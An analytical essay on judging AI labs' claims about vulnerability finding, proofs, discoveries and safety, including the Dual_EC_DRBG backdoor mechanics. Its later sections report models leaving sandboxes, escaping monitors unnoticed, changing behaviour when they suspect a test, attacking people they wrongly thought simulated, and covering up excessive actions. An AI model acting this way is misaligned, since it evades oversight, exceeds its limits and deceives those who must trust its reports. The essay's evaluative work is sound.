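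As an example with invented numbers, suppose AISI had a 70% chance of getting such results if Anthropic's claim of a large improvement was true and a 10% chance if the company was exaggerating. The likelihood ratio is then 7, and a prior probability of 50% for the claim rises to about 88%.

Later results mostly supported the claim. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also captured a second network, which the earlier version had failed to capture, in 3 of 10. But by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also captured the first network, in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead over its rivals was brief.

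In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it was simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He and Lie had already reported that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Aisle started from flaws that Anthropic had described, which made them easier to find. AISI mainly measured how well models attack a system, while Schneier was talking about how well they search code, so Mythos could have been a large advance in attacking and a modest one in searching.

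### The ledger

Anthropic has published a running ledger of its findings since May. The counts below are the ones Anthropic (2026) gave on 2 November. They cover all severities and include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Anthropic chose which to send |
| Judged valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | Mostly six security firms working for Anthropic |
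| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched (repaired) | 629 | Maintainers |

The 94.2% figure is a late but fairly good answer to the question about false alarms, though it needs some discounting. The firms count a flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer will probably never fix it. Anthropic also sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates the firms haven't reviewed. And 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that.

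The 629 patches are the most reliable number in the table, because the maintainers don't work for Anthropic and had to change their own software, but they amount to only 12% of the reports. In June, Schneier had found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and thought the data looked suspicious.

The low number is weak evidence either way, because maintainers would leave trivial flaws alone but would also fall behind on real ones if they had too many. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Maintainers who complain about Anthropic's hype also report being overloaded. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He wrote in May that his team was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024.

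Firefox suggests what happens when a project has more capacity. According to the same update, the browser's developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Part of the increase could have come from searching harder the second time, but Mozilla would be unlikely to make 271 repairs to one product if the flaws were imaginary.

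### Dates that outsiders can't check

The ledger contains 7,349 hashes, one for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each hash has a commitment date, which Anthropic takes from its own records. Anthropic acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first put it on the page.

This loses the main advantage of a hash. Someone who saved a copy of the page in September can prove that a hash was there then, but they have only Anthropic's word for anything earlier. The gap can be long, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, both times in bulk, when Garrity (2026) examined it in September for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

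The dates matter most when someone else fixes a flaw. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may well have found all 18 first, but a private record can't prove it, just as Charles Jackson's sealed packet about ether couldn't prove that he knew before the surgeons did. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing hashes on the day it computes them, which would take little effort and reveal nothing about the flaws.

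Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched findings where the ledger listed 202. He questioned the company's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were valid, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison seems unfair, since the 247 were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries at the time, about the share of invalid findings that a 91.4% rate would predict. However, most of the other entries were still waiting for a fix, so the share could have risen later.

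### How serious the flaws were

Anthropic's claim was about serious flaws, and here the evidence got worse as more independent people looked.

| When | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors working for Anthropic | 198 reports | Agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% |
| May | Six security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical | 90.6% valid, 62.4% high or critical |
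| September | Maintainers | Findings that both they and Claude had rated | 51.3% high or critical, against 91.5% by Claude's rating |

Carlini and colleagues estimated the total from the 198 reports and qualified the estimate with "if these results hold", but the results did not hold. The maintainers know their own software best but may prefer not to call its flaws critical, so the correct figure could be between theirs and the firms'.

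By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) as high or critical in severity. If 90.6% were valid, and maintainers would agree with the severity rating for 56% of those (51.3 divided by 91.5), about 3,150 would remain. This assumes that the flaws maintainers have rated so far are typical, which is far from certain. Still, the claim of "thousands of serious flaws" was probably true, although Mythos's own count was probably about double the true number.

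The figures for curl look much worse. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it. Somebody else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After some hours of review, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but that AI tools in general are now far better at finding flaws than the older kind.

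The curl result is better explained by curl having very few flaws left to find than by bad luck. If each of the five findings had a 90.6% chance of being valid, the chance that no more than one would survive was about 1 in 2,800. A hypothetical scanner might catch 95% of real flaws and raise a false alarm on one sound function in a thousand. In a program with 10,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, about 83% of its reports would be right. If only two functions were flawed, 16% of its reports would be right, although the scanner is no worse. Other AI tools had already led curl's developers to fix 200 to 300 bugs in the previous 8 to 10 months, so Mythos was searching unusually clean code.

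A second scan, in November, did no better. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that an Anthropic service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which his team confirmed five and called 36 "just bugs". He doesn't know which model the service uses, and his team had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability since the first scan. The result is a reason to expect false alarms from Anthropic's tools, but it shouldn't count as a second test of Mythos.

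### Proofs from unreleased models

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The company said the model had solved five of the six problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. This claim, too, was well above the trend. The best public model that the MathArena project tested on the same problems scored 13 points.

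The trend predicted this result poorly, but better evidence was soon available. OpenAI published the model's proofs with the announcement, so any competent mathematician could check them. The problems were only days old, which made memorised solutions very unlikely. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, whose solutions had been marked by the contest's official graders.

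The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different problem at the time. Pupils work alone and each hand in one set of answers. Tao argued that if a team could confer, submit only its best attempt and quietly withdraw when nothing worked, pupils who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold. OpenAI said that its model had kept to the pupils' time limits and used no tools, but its announcement left out how much computing the model had used and how many attempts it had chosen from. Those omissions didn't affect the proofs, but they made it harder to compare the model with a gifted teenager.

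*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Anthropic model discovered for 3SUM, the well-known problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. The same idea lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, so it won't speed up anyone's software. The result matters because researchers had used the old assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

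An outsider who heard only the claim might have classed it with perpetual motion. Decades of attempts had failed, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many experts considered a closely related problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. But nobody had proved the hardness assumption, except for restricted kinds of algorithm. It resembled the belief that secure communication needs a shared secret, which was also unproven. In any case, the paper contains the whole proof, and Claude checked the main results in Lean, so a low starting probability no longer mattered after the first day. Other mathematicians could work on the proof immediately, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared within the month.

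The two authors disclose that Claude found the algorithm and that they simplified, strengthened and explained it. For example, the original proof gave only a method that relies on random choices, and they removed the randomness.

Vassilevska Williams then tried to find out how much the secret model had mattered. She had thought of the same approach years earlier, and her student Shyan Akmal had written up their failed attempts in 2023 without publishing them. She gave two public Claude models those notes and two published papers, and asked them to finish the work. Each model succeeded with two prompts in not much more than an hour. When she left out the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

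She concluded that the internal model had been unnecessary, because she and Akmal had been so close. That may slightly understate the model's contribution. She picked which papers to attach after seeing Claude's proof, which removed much of the searching. Her failed runs also suggest that the hard part was thinking of the approach, which the public models couldn't do without the notes. Still, this is one of the few cases where anyone has measured what a secret model added, and the test took one person a few hours with products anybody can buy.

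By the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both refuted another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review of its proof. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which makes them far freer than the assessors it has since let into its offices. Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof impossible to read, so the group wrote a clearer one before publication.

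Lean had already checked OpenAI's proof, so the reviewers' main task was to understand it. The page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". An outsider can be sure that such a theorem is true before anyone fully understands why.

A result can be checkable without being a proof in Lean. In July Anthropic published two codebreaking results from Mythos, a model it still hadn't released: an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Green (2026), a cryptographer, could discuss both in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* without access to the model.

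### The CRISPR-like enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did, but people had moved on to arguing about who had found it.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

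Anthropic had already told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. If this is true, the Copenhagen work could not have leaked by the two most obvious routes. It doesn't address Mestre's own suspicion, because people who know a field can steer a search towards promising areas without having seen anyone's unpublished results.

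The match between the two findings is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both groups could search the same public databases, and if those contain only a few striking systems that nobody has described, two good searches will often find the same one. GCHQ's mathematicians and the American academics developed the same cryptography within a few years of each other, without a shared database.

The claim that "Claude found it largely on its own" deserved a probability of about 36% on the day it was announced. That is the rate for historical claimants with money at stake, used here because no one had checked a similar claim before. If the match is twice as likely when people guided the search heavily as when they didn't (an invented ratio), the probability falls to 22%. The dispute was unresolved in early October. The Copenhagen team could strengthen its case by showing dated drafts, and Anthropic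 could do so by publishing everything its staff told the agents.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, the American entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best open model in the world. His small company, HyperWrite, had adapted it from a Meta model, using a training method that supposedly taught it to detect and correct its own mistakes. He said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every test he had tried.

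Most of the warning signs were visible that day. A tiny company was claiming to have overtaken the largest laboratories, and it had not yet published its training data. Shumer also reported a score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AI researcher Hugh Zhang pointed out that more than 1% of the official answers were probably wrong, so a model that solved the problems correctly should have scored lower.

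But Shumer had also released the model itself, so people could test it instead of arguing about base rates. Within days the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it and found that it did worse than the Meta model it came from. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and offered the testers private access to a version running on a server. That version did considerably better, though still not as well as he had claimed.

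The private version was a much weaker test because Artificial Analysis could choose the questions but couldn't see which model was answering them. Users soon reported signs that the answers were coming from Anthropic's Claude. The SEC alleged a similar substitution at Theranos, which it said had tested investors' blood on other companies' machines. The accusation against Shumer remains unproved. He apologised on 10 September for getting ahead of himself. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied that the server had ever used Claude and said a bug in the scoring code had inflated two of the scores.

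Whether this was fraud or honest error, outsiders discovered in less than a week that the released model didn't perform as advertised, compared with 26 years for Keely. Publishing a hash of the model's files with the scores would have ruled out the excuse about the upload.

### Can anyone refute a claim of AI reasoning?

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that claims about AI deriving new science aren't properly scientific. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be open to refutation, and says that the laboratories withhold what anyone would need to refute the claims.

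Mossel gives several reasons why claimed AI discoveries are hard to evaluate. Outsiders can't search a model's training data, so they can't tell a discovery from something the model read in another language or another form. Companies keep changing their models, so nobody can repeat the experiments. They rarely publish the full conversation between the researchers and the model, so some of the ideas may have come from the researchers. Failed attempts go unreported, and nobody knows what the same people could have achieved without AI. For any such discovery, Mossel therefore wants public access to the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model, and a complete transcript.

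A result can be refuted even if the explanation of it can't. If the algorithm for 3SUM had been wrong, somebody could have shown this without knowing anything about Claude. Mossel would probably agree, since he is objecting to claims about machines that reason, and a correct theorem is a different claim. But some claims about the machines can also be tested without knowing how they work, as one of his own examples helps to show. He cites a study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, who changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems to test whether models reason or remember, and saw the models' scores fall.

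| Claim | How outsiders could refute it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | Check it in Lean | The proof |
| The flaw is real | Reproduce it | The maintainer's help |
| The model can solve new problems | Set it new problems | Use of a fixed version of the model |
| The model found this without human ideas | Look for the ideas in its instructions | The full transcript |
| The idea wasn't in the training data | Search the data | The training data |
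| AI made the research faster | Compare it with similar work done without AI | A record of every attempt, and a comparison group |

Physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel showed that the third row can work even for a company's best models. He challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field, choosing one that was hard because it needed a great deal of computing rather than a lucky idea. A month later Claude had done it. Anthropic hosts his account, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), on its website, but he set the problem, and a failure would have been as easy to recognise as a success. If nobody outside a laboratory can use a model, the laboratory chooses every problem whose solution the public sees, unless it lets an outsider set some.

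Carlini and colleagues argued that a model can't find a previously unknown flaw from memory, because the flaw can't have been in its training data, so the model must have worked it out. The argument is good for flaws that really were unknown, but weaker for those that turned out to be duplicates or that maintainers had already patched. This is another reason to want trustworthy dates in the ledger.

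Mossel's case is strongest in the last three rows. The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzymes is almost exactly what he warned about, and more work on the enzymes won't settle it. But his remedy is too demanding. A laboratory that published its training code, data and models would be giving away its business, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a refusal. It would give up far less by releasing a transcript, which outsiders could use to answer the question that people argue about most.

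Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* partly documents how Claude wrote a proof over about eleven days in August, giving a timeline with extracts from the model's reasoning. The company chose the extracts, so they can't rule out a hint elsewhere in the transcripts. If Anthropic considers full transcripts too revealing to publish, it could publish a hash of each one on the day of a discovery and let a private reviewer read the transcript when somebody like Mestre objects.

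## Claims that an AI system is safe

AISI's testers needed only one successful run to show that Mythos Preview could take over their simulated company network. One run can't establish a safety claim, which is a claim that a model will not do something or will do it only rarely. Each good run makes such a claim only slightly more likely, although a single bad run can refute it.

### The rule of three

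Suppose testers run a model n times and it never misbehaves. If the model has probability p of misbehaving in each run, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A model that failed at that rate and handled a million requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

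The likelihood ratios are also discouraging. The table compares a model that never fails with models that fail at various rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean trials | Likelihood ratio in favour of a model that never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1.001 |

A thousand trials without a failure practically rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but they are almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate is far too high for the worst failures, such as helping someone build a weapon.

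Even the 0.3% limit depends on several assumptions. The trials must be independent. If the 1,000 trials are ten scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are effectively only ten trials and the limit is 26%. The testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The developers must not have kept adjusting the model until it passed these particular trials, since that would produce a clean record however the model behaved elsewhere. Finally, the model must behave the same way in trials as it does in use, and this assumption causes the most trouble with AI.

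### The secret tables in DES

Cryptographers have the same difficulty, because calling a cipher secure means claiming that no practical way to break it exists. In two cases, the NSA influenced a public standard without explaining its choices, which strengthened one standard and apparently sabotaged the other.

The US National Bureau of Standards published the full design of DES in 1975 and adopted it as a federal standard two years later. IBM and the NSA withheld only the reasoning behind its S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six binary digits with four. The rest of DES is fairly simple, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on these tables. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford found odd regularities in them and suspected a trap door.

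People at IBM gave different accounts of what the NSA had done. Walter Tuchman, who later reviewed Skipjack, said it had dictated nothing. His colleague Alan Konheim recalled that IBM had sent the tables to Washington and got different ones back.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. The attack worked well on several other ciphers, but it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break the full DES, and various small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their design rules secret because the rules would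 have revealed the attack.

The tables were good but not perfect. In 1993 the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another kind of attack that needed fewer messages and that the designers had not prepared for.

The most serious weakness in DES was its key length, which was public. A key has only 56 bits, and a US Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a short key was enough. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

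### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys. NIST, the US standards agency, approved it in 2006. The method relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

The standard specified two points on the curve, P and Q, without explaining where they came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out what somebody could do who knew a number e for which P = eQ:

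1. The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs the first coordinate of the point sQ, with 16 binary digits removed.
2. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, which gives a short list of candidates for sQ.
3. The attacker multiplies each candidate by e. For the right one, e × sQ = s × eQ = sP.
4. The generator uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number, so the attacker can predict everything it will output from then on. The next output shows which candidate was right.

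Whoever chose the points could easily have started with Q, picked e and calculated P. Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse anyone of doing this. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. The case for a deliberate back door is very strong, but it is still circumstantial because nobody has published e.

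### How an outsider could have told them apart

Looking up the NSA's record would not have helped much, because the same agency was behind both standards. The standards themselves contained more useful evidence.

| | DES in 1977 | Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What lacked an explanation | Design rules for the S-boxes | Origin of P and Q |
| Could an honest designer explain it cheaply? | Perhaps not, as the rules might reveal methods of attack | Yes |
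| Could anyone show how a weakness might be hidden there? | No | Yes |
| Weakness visible without the secret | Short key | Slow, with slightly uneven output |
| Alternatives | Few public ones | Three other generators in the same standard |

The best clue was probably the lack of an explanation for P and Q, since an honest designer would have lost nothing by giving one. Designers who need arbitrary constants can derive them by a public procedure, such as hashing a published phrase, so everyone can see that they couldn't have rigged them. The standard described a way for users to generate their own points, but products had to use the published ones to get federal certification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten honest designers would explain their choice and no dishonest designer would. Silence is then ten times as likely from a dishonest designer, and it raises the probability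 of a back door from 20% to 71%.

Outsiders in 1977 couldn't know that publishing the S-box rules would reveal a secret attack, but it was a reasonable guess about an agency whose job included breaking codes. Critics of DES could only say that the tables looked odd, whereas Shumow and Ferguson could describe exactly how someone would have cheated with Dual_EC_DRBG and how much he would have gained. Some doubt remained about whether anyone had cheated, but three other generators were available, so there was hardly any reason to risk using Dual_EC_DRBG.

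The critics of DES were wrong about the tables but right about the key length, which they could judge accurately because they only had to count the possible keys and estimate the price of a chip.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for hiding safeguards

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a cipher. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts look for flaws. Skipjack violated the principle while it was classified. DES and Dual_EC_DRBG formally satisfied it, but unexplained design choices caused trouble in both.

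AI developers can reasonably reply that their safeguards usually have nothing like a key. A company may use a filter to block dangerous requests, or a second model to monitor the first. If it publishes a list of the cases its filter misses, attackers can use the list the same day, while fixing the filter may take weeks. Monitoring also raises a problem that Kerckhoffs didn't have. Text on the internet often ends up in the training data of later models, so publishing a gap in the monitoring could reveal it to the systems the company is trying to monitor.

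This justifies hiding particular gaps, but not how well the safeguard works overall. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the public in November 2026, is an example. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version's, and that Anthropic calls them just as robust. Blocks would drop if the filters had become better at letting innocent requests through, but also if they were missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of known attacks that each version stopped, which would tell an attacker very little.

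A company can also invite people to attack a filter without explaining how it works. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* says the company tests the filters on its stronger models partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. This is a black-box test, and the payment gives testers a good reason to try hard.

Kerckhoffs's principle still works as a rule for deciding what to rely on. Secrecy may hide a safeguard's weaknesses from criminals, but is much less likely to hide them from the model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Mythos Preview, the company uses that model for work on security and safeguards. An argument that such a model is safe should therefore not depend on keeping Anthropic's monitoring methods secret from it.

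### The low rating for Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved users. When Anthropic released it in November 2026, the company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

"Low" is hard to test because Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to it. The company called the corresponding risk "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, so the wording at least shows the direction of change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the latest rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides close cases by "vibes". He adds that most of these decisions are good.

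The best published figure supporting the rating comes from tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size. The difference between Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) and Opus 5.5 (3.3%) means nothing by itself, since it would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to detect reliably. At a rate of 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 still sometimes goes outside its limits, so the claim can only be that it does so rarely. The rate in real use may differ, because most users don't put the model in a sandbox with security holes.

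Anthropic's test measured how often the model left the sandbox when nobody had asked it to, while AISI measured how well a pre-release version could leave when told to try. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, in the least protected sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had escaped unnoticed in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its written reasoning, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

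The two results are compatible. Anthropic explains in its April report that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, so it estimates the two chances separately. The sandbox figures suggest that attempts have become much rarer since Mythos 5, while AISI's figures suggest that an attempt is now more likely to go unnoticed. Multiplying 3.1% by 45% would not give a valid overall risk, because the two teams used different sandboxes and gave the model different instructions. But a low rating that once relied on both chances being small now has to rely more on the model not attempting harm.

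### When the model suspects a test

The more serious problem is that Mythos 5.2 often seems to suspect it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of runs.

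Volkswagen's cars passed the official test because their software recognised it. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves well in tests for a similar reason, but a model could behave better when it recognises a test without intending to deceive anyone, just as most people do when they drive more carefully near a police car.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, and in 960 of them it considers that it might be in a test. If those 960 runs don't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, only 40 useful trials remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

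That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own automated audits, which provide a narrower measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a second model judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Discarding 43% of the 1,000 clean trials leaves 570 and a limit of only 0.5%.

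The choice between these figures affects how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 could be due to Mythos 5.2 suspecting a test. Suppose Mythos 5.2 has the same tendencies as Mythos 5, except that it always behaves well when it suspects a test. If suspicion changes its behaviour in 43% of runs, it should still have left the sandbox in about 22% of scenarios (57% of 39%). It actually left in 3.1%, so most of the improvement would have to be real. But if suspicion changes its behaviour in 96% of runs, it should have left in only 1.6% of scenarios, and suspicion alone could account for the whole improvement. Both calculations are only rough checks because the figures come from different tests.

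cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. That is a fair criticism, and the direction isn't obvious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and it attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. For Mythos 5, then, believing that nothing was real may have made its behaviour worse.

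Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice, because a model that behaves badly when it wrongly thinks it is in a simulation could make the same mistake in real use. Good behaviour should be treated differently, since a model that behaves well because it thinks it is in a test may have no such reason in real use.

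Models' written reasoning used to give testers some help because it often revealed what a model was thinking about, but AISI's findings suggest that it is becoming less dependable for this. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some of these changes have come faster than they expected. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence now that the model didn't suspect one, and even the example's count of 40 useful trials may be too high.

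### How Anthropic tries to get round the problem

Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview describes two remedies, one of which is to suppress the internal activity that seems to represent awareness of a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This led to modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. The experiment measures what cheema wants to know, but Anthropic admits it has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model whose good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. Anthropic also didn't use the method in its most realistic audits.

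The other remedy is to watch what the model does in real work. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before outside customers did, and the company treats the records of that use as its main protection against test awareness. A model doing a real job can still wrongly suspect a test, but the records at least show how it behaves in real use.

Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview during complex internal work rather than in its tests. In rare cases, an early version took excessive measures to finish a difficult task and then appeared to cover them up. In response, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised such behaviour.

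But real work exposes people to the failures it reveals. The same report quotes Anthropic's admission that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first put the model to work internally. Staff also give a model mostly ordinary tasks, so their records contain few of the rare, extreme situations where a failure would be worst.

Outsiders are better able to judge Mythos 5.2 than they were Mythos Preview, because anyone can use Fable 5.2, which shares the same model. Ordinary users will soon have run far more trials of that model than any laboratory could. Outsiders can't monitor all those trials, so many failures will go unnoticed, but a few well-documented serious failures would be enough to challenge the low rating.

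### What a reader can check in a redacted report

Anthropic publishes long reports that argue for its risk ratings, with some passages cut. In the April report, it says it cut text that might help people misuse AI or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. In four footnotes, it marks cuts in the argument and gives protecting intellectual property as the reason for each.

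The table sets out the main steps of the April argument, which concludes that the risk from Mythos Preview is very low.

| Step | Evidence Anthropic gives | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models had no hidden dangerous goals | No warning signs during heavy use | Partly, since the public used those models too |
| Training did not reward seeking power | A search of its training tasks | Almost nothing, since the tasks are secret |
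| Monitoring during training catches bad behaviour | It caught about 90% of a set of realistic cheating methods | Only the description of what it missed |
| The model can't reliably hide what it is doing | About 3.8% success on one test of secret tasks, and low success on another | One test is public, but the other and the model are not |
| Good behaviour in tests carries over to real use | Records of staff use, and the suppression experiment | Almost nothing |
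| The overall risk is therefore very low | Anthropic's judgement | Whether it follows from the other steps |

The cuts affect the first two steps, the discussion of whether training had spoiled the tests, and the comparison of what the model can do with and without written reasoning. But most of what a reader can't check would be uncheckable even if nothing had been cut. For example, the statement that Anthropic searched its training tasks and found nothing alarming is uncut, but a reader has to take the company's word for it.

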